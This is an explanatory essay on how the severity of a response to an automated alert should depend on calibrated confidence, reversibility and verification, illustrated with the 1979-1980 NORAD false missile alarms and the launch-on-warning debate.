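# How response severity should scale with confidence in automated threat alerts

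## When acting on an alert is worth the risk of being wrong

An automated alert is a machine's report that a threat may be present, made before anyone has confirmed it. Satellites and radars raise alerts about missiles, which leave the least time to decide. Other alerts come from hospital software that flags patients who may be getting worse, sensors that watch for intruders, programs that monitor computers for hacking, and AI companies' filters that look for users who may be planning violence. Some alerts are false alarms, and some threats are missed because they raise no alert or because nobody acts on the alert they raise. The people who design the response must decide in advance how far it may go based on the alert alone.

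The usual approach is a graded response, a set of actions ordered by severity, each with its own evidence requirement. For example, a nurse checks on a patient before a doctor starts a drug. Setting these requirements takes a little arithmetic, most of which comes from medicine and environmental economics, where the same problem arose in other forms.

### Four things that people run together

Whether to act on an alert depends on four things. The first is how bad the threat would be if it were real. The second is confidence, the probability that the alert is true given everything known when the decision is made. The third is the chance of verifying the alert in the time available, which means checking it against evidence from a different source. A second reading from the same sensor does not count. The fourth is how much harm the response would do if the alert were false, and whether the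 response is reversible, meaning that someone could undo its effects with little effort or loss.

Suppose a smoke detector goes off in a room full of computers. A fire there would be ruinous, but that doesn't make this alarm more likely to be real. A guard can check the room within two minutes. Calling the fire brigade does little harm and can be cancelled with a second call, whereas flooding the room would permanently destroy the machines. The seriousness of a fire alone doesn't justify opening the sprinklers at the first beep, because that decision also depends on how likely a fire is and whether the guard can check first.

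### From base rate to confidence

A detector's accuracy is not the confidence in its alerts. The missing ingredient is the base rate, which is how often the threat is present among all the situations the system watches. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real threats that the detector catches, and *f* for the share of harmless situations that set it off. Then

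confidence after an alert = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

Suppose the base rate of threats is 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 99% of threats and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations. In 100,000 situations, it catches 99 of the 100 threats and gives 999 false alarms in the 99,900 harmless situations. Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are true, or about 9%. This share is the detector's precision, and it is also the confidence in an alert when nothing else is known about it.

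Most people guess a far higher number because they focus on the 99% and forget how many situations are harmless. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches a small computer network for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log entries a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten entries. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, even a detector that caught every trace could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% of alerts would be real. The inputs were Axelsson's guesses, but the lesson does not depend on them. When threats are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines what share of alerts are real. In the example above, perfect detection would leave the confidence at about 9%,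 while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

Low precision also affects how people respond to alerts. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate each one, and repeated an old piece of security lore that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. People who have experienced many false alarms react more slowly or weakly to new ones, which is called alarm fatigue. This makes them miss true alerts, so they may catch fewer threats with a detector tuned to catch everything than with a more selective one.

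Verifying each alert with an independent check can greatly increase confidence in it. If the check confirms 95% of real threats and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms, it will confirm about 94 of the 99 true alerts and about 20 of the 999 false ones, so 82% of the 114 confirmed alerts will be true. The check is slightly less accurate than the detector on both real threats and false alarms, but it raises confidence from 9% to 82% because the detector has already removed most of the harmless situations. However, the check also wrongly clears five real threats, in addition to the one the detector missed.

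### The threshold for acting

How much confidence is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C_wrong be the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let C_miss be the net loss from not acting on a true alert: the harm that the action would have prevented, less whatever the action costs when it is right. At confidence *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, since it is a mistake only if the alert is false. Holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

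*p* > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in any unit they share. Doctors have had the same rule since 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with C_miss and H with C_wrong gives the formula for alerts.

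Suppose missing a real threat does 100 units of harm. An action that does 1 unit of harm if the alert is false is worth taking when the probability that the alert is real is above 1/101, or about 1%. For a drastic action that does 400 units of harm if the alert is false, the threshold is 400/500, or 80%. The table compares these thresholds with the worked example. Each threshold is for choosing the action over doing nothing.

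| What the operator knows | Real threats (per 100,000 situations) | Harmless situations | Confidence | Mild action (above 1%) | Severe action (above 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert yet, only the base rate | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | No | No |
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 9% | Yes | No |
| Alert, and the check confirms it | 94 | 20 | 82% | Yes | Yes |
| Alert, and the check does not confirm it | 5 | 979 | 0.5% | No | No |

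The first alert therefore justifies only the mild action, even though the detector is "99% accurate", and the severe action has to wait for the check. If the check does not confirm the alert, confidence falls below the threshold for even the mild action, so a well-built system stands down. Even when both tests are positive, confidence exceeds the threshold for the severe action by only two percentage points. If the true base rate were 1 in 1,200 instead of 1 in 1,000, confidence after both tests would be just under 80%, too low for the severe action, and few operators know their base rate that exactly.

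Comparing confidence with the threshold also requires the confidence to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the alerts are real. Of the alerts that a calibrated system marks as 80% likely, four in five are real. Uncalibrated confidence can exceed the threshold when the real probability is well below it. This may happen when a language model states its confidence in its own answer.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested calibration and the threshold formula together on a standard network traffic dataset. They weighted a missed attack 10 times as heavily as a needless investigation, which gives a threshold of about 9%. They reported that escalating calibrated alerts above that threshold cut the weighted loss by orders of magnitude compared with escalating raw scores above 50% or 70%. The result is weaker than it sounds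 because no analysts took part, and the scoring used the same 10-to-1 weights that had produced the threshold, which strongly favored that rule. Their extra safeguard, escalating any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, could have no effect because the 9% threshold already escalates all such alerts. The exercise does show how far a natural-looking cutoff such as 50% can be from the right one when one mistake is much worse than the other.

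Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails when the probability and the stakes are not separate quantities, as is the case in much of medicine. Doctors often define an illness by the event they hope to prevent, such as a second blood clot, so the clot is counted twice, once as a probability and once as a loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the underlying condition as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must be for treatment to be worthwhile. That threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 2 patients in 100 and prevents 80% of clots, and a harm counts as much as a clot, the drug is worth giving when the risk of a clot is above 2.5%. Some alerts concern a present fact, such as whether a burglar is in the building, which doesn't depend on what anyone does next. Others forecast an event, such as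 a patient deteriorating or a user turning violent, and acting on them is worthwhile only to the extent that the action would change what happens.

### More actions, more thresholds

Real systems usually have more options than a single action or nothing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended their 1975 medical rule to cover testing. They derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. The doctor orders the test between the two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor does nothing, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing, because a negative result would not change the plan and the test has its own risks.

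With a longer list of actions, each one has a threshold against the next milder one, and the formula uses the differences between the two: how much more loss the stronger action causes if the alert is false, and how much more it prevents if the alert is true. An effective mild action can therefore raise the threshold for the severe one a good deal. Suppose the mild action in the example would by itself prevent 40 of the 100 units of loss. The severe action would then cause 399 more units of loss than the mild one if the alert is false and prevent only 60 more if it is true. Its threshold rises from 80% to 87%, and the confirmed alert at 82% no longer reaches it. The 80% threshold applies when the mild action only buys time and is about to lapse, leaving a choice between the severe action and nothing.

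### Irreversible actions and closing windows

The formula assumes that someone must decide now. Often the decision can wait, and then irreversibility matters in itself, apart from the harm it adds. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about land. Developing a valley is permanent, but a planner who leaves it alone today can still develop it next year, when they will know more about what each choice is worth.

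Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to one inequality. A planner who must commit now gets, at best, the expected value of developing or the expected value of preserving, whichever is larger. A planner who can wait sees how things turn out and picks the better course in each case, and so gets the average of the larger values. That average is never lower and is usually higher. The difference is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open. According to Fisher, waiting is worth nothing if no information will arrive or if the choice will not stay open.

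If nobody can undo the severe action, waiting for more evidence can be better than acting even when confidence is above the 80% threshold. When other evidence has brought confidence to 85%, acting at once has an expected loss of 60 (a 15% chance of a mistake that loses 400), and doing nothing has an expected loss of 85, so the simple formula favors acting. But if the independent check has yet to run and can finish before the threat does any harm, waiting for the result has an expected loss of about 5.5. Immediate action is then worthwhile only above 98.7% confidence, because above that level even a negative result would leave confidence over 80% and could not change the decision. This higher threshold doesn't apply to an action that the operator can undo with little loss if the check comes back negative.

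Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never ruled out irreversible acts. Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting, but acting today may still be the better choice. They also describe a case that favors acting sooner. Sometimes only the act itself can provide the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, and this strengthens the case for doing at least a little now. Sending a guard to investigate an alert is an act of this sort. Demolishing the building would also settle whether there was a bomb in it, but the damage would outweigh the value of knowing, so small experiments are the useful ones.

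Time pressure lowers the confidence needed for immediate severe action. If the threat has a 50% chance of striking before the check is complete, the threshold drops from 98.7% to 88%. If the check has no chance of finishing in time, the threshold returns to 80%. Frazier and Yu (2007) proved a general result of this kind in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*. In their model, a decision-maker receives evidence one piece at a time, incurs a small penalty for each delay, and faces a deadline of uncertain timing. The best policy requires strong evidence early and steadily less as the deadline nears. The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the probability distribution of the deadline, that both kinds of error carry the same penalty, and that running out of time carries at least half that penalty. If the penalty for running out of time is smaller, the decision-maker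 may do better to let the deadline pass than to guess.

As time runs out, there is less to gain by waiting, so the confidence needed to act falls, but only to the ordinary threshold. People who invoke urgency tend to overlook this limit. In the example, the ordinary threshold for the severe action is 80% whether an hour or a second is left. An operator with 9% confidence and no time to check therefore has a reason to take the mild action quickly, but no reason to take the severe one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same difficulty in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes policies built around a waiting time.

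The threat may be irreversible too. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that those who worry most about irreversible damage to the climate want to "act, then learn", since the damage may be permanent by the time the evidence is in. On this view, precaution keeps later choices open. Sunstein also concedes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that irreversible harms sometimes lie on every side of a decision. For alerts, both arguments favor a step that halts the threat for now and that someone can undo later, such as locking an account or delaying a shipment, and they conflict only when no such step exists.

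### When a miss would be a catastrophe

A serious objection to this caution is that if a miss would be terrible enough, severe action is right even at very low confidence, and demanding proof is reckless. Dick Cheney, then US vice president, made the best-known statement of this view in November 2001, after a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. He said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response", according to a passage the journalist Ron Suskind read aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

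When a miss would be very costly, the formula supports severe action at low confidence, perhaps lower than its users would like. If the severe action's cost stays at 400 and the cost of a miss rises from 100 to 40,000, the threshold falls from 80% to about 1%. There is also some historical support for acting before proof is available. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how regulators repeatedly set aside early warnings for lack of proof, as with asbestos and lung disease, and often had the proof only when it was too late to prevent severe damage.

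But the threshold is low only if the 400 stays fixed. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books, 2008), a review of Sunstein's book of the same name, Jeremy Waldron reports Sunstein's complaint that the doctrine gives too little weight to the costs of the response. Waldron's own example is the United States' invasion of Iraq over weapons that did not exist, which led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and an occupation with no end in sight. A threshold of 1% means accepting up to 99 mistaken severe actions for each one that averts a catastrophe. That may be tolerable for evacuations but not for wars, where a mistake can do as much harm as the feared threat. When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

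The objection also assumes that the severe action would prevent the loss and that nothing milder would do nearly as well. Cheney's wording hides the second assumption, because treating a 1% chance as a certainty means choosing the response that would be best if the threat were certain. The best response to a 1% chance may be different, such as watching the scientists closely. Someone also has to know that the chance is 1%. If it is really 0.1%, acting in the example does about ten times as much harm as it prevents on average, and for threats that have almost never happened, there is no record to calibrate such a small number against.

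Some philosophers answer that when probabilities are unknowable, one should ignore them and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to cases where knowledge of the probabilities is unavailable or very insecure, the decision-maker cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable worst outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. Insurance meets these conditions because the worst outcome of buying it is a wasted premium, but a severe response that could itself cause a catastrophe does not, because it guarantees no safe minimum. Maximin therefore succeeds as an objection to requiring near-certainty before every strong measure, and is most convincing when the measure would do little harm if mistaken, but it gives much weaker support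 to a drastic act that can't be reversed.

### When two sources count as one

The jump from 9% to 82% depended on the check's errors being independent of the detector's. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together. For example, two instruments may share a faulty power supply, or two analysts may have read the same mistaken report. When this happens, the second source's agreement with the first adds no evidence.

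Even if the detector and the check share only a few errors, confidence after confirmation can fall too low for the severe action. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the detector's false alarms comes from a fault that also makes the check wrong every time. The check then wrongly confirms about 30 false alarms instead of 20, and confidence after confirmation is 76%, which is too low. If the shared fault causes 5% of false alarms, confidence is 58%; if it causes all of them, the check leaves confidence at about 9%. The designer needs to know how often the two sources fail together, and even good accuracy figures for each source alone don't show this.

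Researchers can measure such overlap in AI models by putting the same questions to dozens of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, despite having no publicly stated link. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which weakens the hope that better models will make better checks on one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

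High confidence does not protect against error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with several of Anthropic's on 46 hard science questions and found that when models shared a wrong answer, each gave it consistently when asked again. One of the comparisons had only 12 shared errors, so that overlap could be chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter measure, which is the share of trials in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all trials in which at least one of them is wrong. A designer could use this measure for other kinds of detector.

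Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can also lead a human reviewer to repeat the detector's errors, even when the reviewer has separate evidence. If a reviewer approves every alert, true or false, confidence stays at 9%, although the record shows two confirmations. A reviewer who forms a view from other evidence before seeing the detector's result comes much closer to the independent check assumed in the arithmetic.

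## Nuclear missile warning and its false alarms

Missile warning leaves little time for a graded response. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, a submarine-launched missile can take far less, and neither can be recalled after launch. In 1979 and 1980, American computers falsely reported a mass Soviet attack several times. The government has since declassified many of the memos from those incidents, which record what officers did before they knew the alerts were false.

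### The three conferences

The center of the system was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It gathered data from satellites and radars and sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the command center in the Pentagon; and that center's backup in Maryland. When something looked like a launch, officers at all four posts joined a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the false alarms, describes the procedure.

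A Missile Display Conference brought together the duty officers, who could do little more than examine the data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the NORAD director contacted the sensor sites and quickly told the other posts whether the launch threatened North America. If NORAD's commander thought it might, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order preliminary steps to help forces survive an attack, such as sending up flying command posts. If NORAD then rated the evidence of an attack as medium or high, the officers were to go straight to a Missile Attack Conference, which brought in the president, the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons.

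| Conference | Who joined | What it could lead to | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Checks on the data | 3,850 |
| Threat Assessment | More senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Steps to protect forces and commanders | 4 |
| Missile Attack | The president and all senior officials | A decision on retaliation | 0 |

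Most Missile Display Conferences were routine. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about a possible threat. Over those 18 months, there were about seven conferences a day. One in 26 concerned a possible threat, and one in about 960 led to a Threat Assessment Conference. None concerned a real attack, and as of October 1980 nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

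The volume of alarms was partly deliberate. Other sources of heat, in the atmosphere and on the ground, can resemble a missile's exhaust, and Hart and Goldwater describe a continuing struggle to keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the officers with false alarms. The conferences limited the consequences of these alarms, because a duty officer could join one several times a day without affecting the bombers.

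One precaution bypassed the conferences. SAC's duty officer had instructions to send the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft at any indication of an attack, without waiting for NORAD or anyone else to confirm it. Waiting was risky because bombers on the ground are easy targets and crews need several minutes to get them away.

### Two kinds of sensor

Confirmation depended on using two kinds of sensor that detect different things, which engineers call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then picked up the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it came from a silo in the Soviet Union. A fire or a patch of sunlight can fool an infrared satellite but leaves no radar track, and space junk can fool a radar but doesn't produce the heat of a launch.

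A false alarm on October 3, 1979 illustrates the value of a second source, in this case another radar. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at 4 a.m. The officer in charge was supposed to bring in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom wrote that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

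That phrase referred to the equipment and gave little indication of whether an attack was under way. A few weeks earlier, another radar had accurately tracked an object and reported the track with high confidence, but the object was falling space debris. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the Mount Hebo alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. However, two days after the event, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) had already called that explanation less probable than it had first seemed, and had found no evidence of a malfunction either. The officer in charge had handled the alert correctly without knowing what had caused it.

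The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four command posts, while every other radar reported only to NORAD. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore check NORAD's analysis against some of the raw data, and doing so exposed the error in both of the worst false alarms.

### November 9, 1979

In the early hours of November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. The staff could not immediately tell that it was false, because the simulation resembled the mass attack they had trained for. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference.

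Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described the next few minutes to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details inconsistent with a real attack. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. NORAD's staff began to see the inconsistencies after about a minute. According to Brown, the officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports three minutes of false data and eight minutes until NORAD's assessment.

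Several command posts showed the same attack at once because they were all displaying copies of one data stream from NORAD. This was a common-cause failure, so their agreement did not confirm the attack, though it might have looked as if it did. SAC and the Pentagon also received sensor data by a separate path, and that data did provide a check.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that NORAD was running attack software to test its computers when the output somehow crossed to the live display. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong training tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate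 test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

The facility came too late to prevent two smaller repeats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data again entered the system as real on March 5 and 6, 1980, both times while a general was watching the test. For the second test, NORAD had given every user 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open to all of them, but an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position. The officers held only Missile Display Conferences, and no forces reacted.

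In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, recounted what Brzezinski had told him about November 9. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand and appeared 17 years later. If it and Brown's memo are accurate, officers doubted the alert within a minute, but Brzezinski, who would have woken the president, didn't learn of their doubts until several minutes later.

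### June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On May 28 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve center's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. The officers treated the readings as a glitch and took no precautions.

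The fault returned on June 3 and lasted half an hour. The timeline below combines Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), a NORAD chronology (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980), and Hart and Goldwater's account.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
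| Soon after | The display clears, and SAC has the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| About 15 | NORAD assesses the warning as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
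| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The officers gave investigators three reasons for not believing the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because its data came by another route, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

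The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference after every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain it as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off precautions. The Pacific Command launched its aircraft because the conference had begun, and they stayed up for several hours. The Pentagon had no way to reassure so many people at once without also raising the alert.

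NORAD added software to catch the fault and put its computers back in their June 3 configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of June 6 the fault came back, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 6. Two minutes later the crews were again on their way to start engines, although everyone knew the system had produced a false attack three days earlier. NORAD declared it had no confidence in the displays, and the Missile Display Conference ended four minutes after the first false number. SAC kept its crews on alert for another 13 minutes. GAO counts a Threat Assessment Conference that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on June 6, confirms that officers kept the incident below that level.

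Most of the repairs improved verification. NORAD removed missile counts from the test message and installed a display of its own outgoing warnings. The four posts kept a voice line open. SAC's crews would no longer act on NORAD's numbers alone. According to Budura, the duty officer now needed either a sufficient confidence rating from NORAD or data directly from the sensors. Because SAC didn't need both, the bomber crews lost little of their lead time.

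### What the officers did and what they held back

| Precaution | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 | June 6, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber crews start engines | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Bombers taxi or take off | No | No | No |
| Fighters take off | Yes, 10 | No | No |
| President's emergency command aircraft | Took off without him | Taxied, then held | Did not move |
| Pacific Command's flying command post | Not reported | Took off | No |
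| Missile Attack Conference | No | No | No |

Accounts of the November false alarm disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that the bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But less than two weeks after the event, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in calming the president, but he was writing a top-secret memo and had access to the logs, so his version is more likely to be right. If it is, the two false alarms caused by the chip prompted a greater response from nuclear forces than the more convincing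 simulation did in November.

All these precautions were reversible, since crews can go back to their barracks and aircraft can land. Hart and Goldwater call the order to start engines prudent because many further steps, all under senior control, were required before an attack mission could begin.

These precautions could have alarmed the Soviet Union. An adversary that sees bombers starting their engines and a presidential command aircraft in the air may raise its own alert, and the first side may then read that as confirmation of the original warning. The United States could undo its own precautions but not the Soviet reaction to them. When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether such a chain reaction could happen, an official would not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

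There is little evidence that this danger came close. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on November 14, 1979 that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". But he wrote after the story had appeared in the American press, and the National Security Archive finds it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything at the time. In his memo *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. The alerts also lasted only minutes and happened when there was no military confrontation. Starting the same engines during the Cuban missile crisis would have been a riskier signal, so whether a precaution is reversible depends partly on who is watching and what they already fear.

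### Near-disaster or working procedure

Officials who handled the false alarms generally thought the procedure had worked. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the computers' errors and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

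GAO, Congress's auditor, wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Its head, Bowsher (1985), testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". He said that false events had not stopped, and that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could still produce different assessments from the same data.

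Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the incidents, objects to judging the warning system by how they ended. If a false alarm had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have launched bombers or done something worse. In Sagan's view, blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape also let the military avoid asking why such small faults could get so far through the system. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, complained at the time of "complacency" about false alerts. Odom wanted an outside commission and argued in his memo *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the military could not be left to review the problems alone.

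The coincidence Sagan describes is plausible. On March 15, 1980, between the two big false alarms, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The possible impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), and the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference. If the chip had failed that night, the satellites would have shown four real launches instead of none, and officers would have had to explain away the other 196 missiles in the false warning.

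The checks worked each time, and the margin was wider than popular accounts suggest, since nobody reached the point of consulting the president. But every success depended on working sensors, quiet skies and a calm political situation, so the three successes are little evidence of how the checks would perform under worse conditions. Brown grew less confident. In June 1980 he wrote that he considered the situation very serious and that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater had noticed confusion after officers decided that the June 3 data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have recognized a real attack that began with stray data.

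### False alarms in Moscow

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system detected what it classified as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. UPI (2019) attributes the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the designers had tried to prevent this by choosing an orbit from which the satellites could see a rising missile against the dark of space, at an angle that reduced the glare from clouds and snow.

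Petrov was right, but his reasoning from the small number of missiles was unreliable. It assumed that an attack would be large, whereas an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centers. The same reasoning would not have exposed the false alarm of November 9, 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one. The American officers had better evidence that night because they could check a second kind of sensor.

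In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a real rocket rising off Norway. It carried scientific instruments, and Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The rocket's path resembled that of a submarine-launched missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it fell into the sea. Unlike the American alerts, this one reached the head of state. Forden, Podvig and Postol warned in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that Russia's warning radars and satellites were breaking down, which increased the risk of an accidental war. With fewer working sensors, officers have less data to check a suspicious signal against.

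### Launching on warning

A false alarm can cause a nuclear war only if a country is prepared to retaliate before the first warhead lands, a policy called launch on warning or launch under attack. The United States built this option into its war plans in the late 1970s, shortly before the false alarms.

Satellites of that era gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, but radar gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the American coast. Officers use some of this time to assess the alert, and crews need some to carry out an order. Brzezinski understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

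The case for the option of launching before an attack lands rests on the land-based missiles. An attacker knows where the silos are and could destroy the missiles in a surprise attack unless they were launched first. An attacker who expects them to be launched in time has less to gain and is less tempted to attack. Submarine missiles could also destroy much of the command system early on, so Hart and Goldwater considered it very important to use the first minutes well. Defenders of the option add that a president should have as many choices as possible, and that taking missiles off alert could make a crisis worse if both sides raced to put them back on.

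They also think critics exaggerate the danger. An essay on the defense site Warrior Maven argues that no president has joined a threat conference that considered using a nuclear weapon. Hart and Goldwater's record up to 1980 supports this for the Missile Attack Conference. But the essay also denies that any threat conference ever took place, which is wrong, since officers held four Threat Assessment Conferences in nine months.

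Wright argues for removing the option to launch on warning. In 2015 the United States had about 1,500 warheads on missiles, 1,050 of them on submarines that an attacker could not find. Wright finds it absurd to think that Russia would be deterred by 1,500 warheads but not by 1,050. If the option adds nothing to deterrence, even a small risk of a mistaken launch is too great. To address the fear of a race to put missiles back on alert, Wright would delete the option from the war plans, so that nobody would have a reason to do so. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, believed that the option had weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened.

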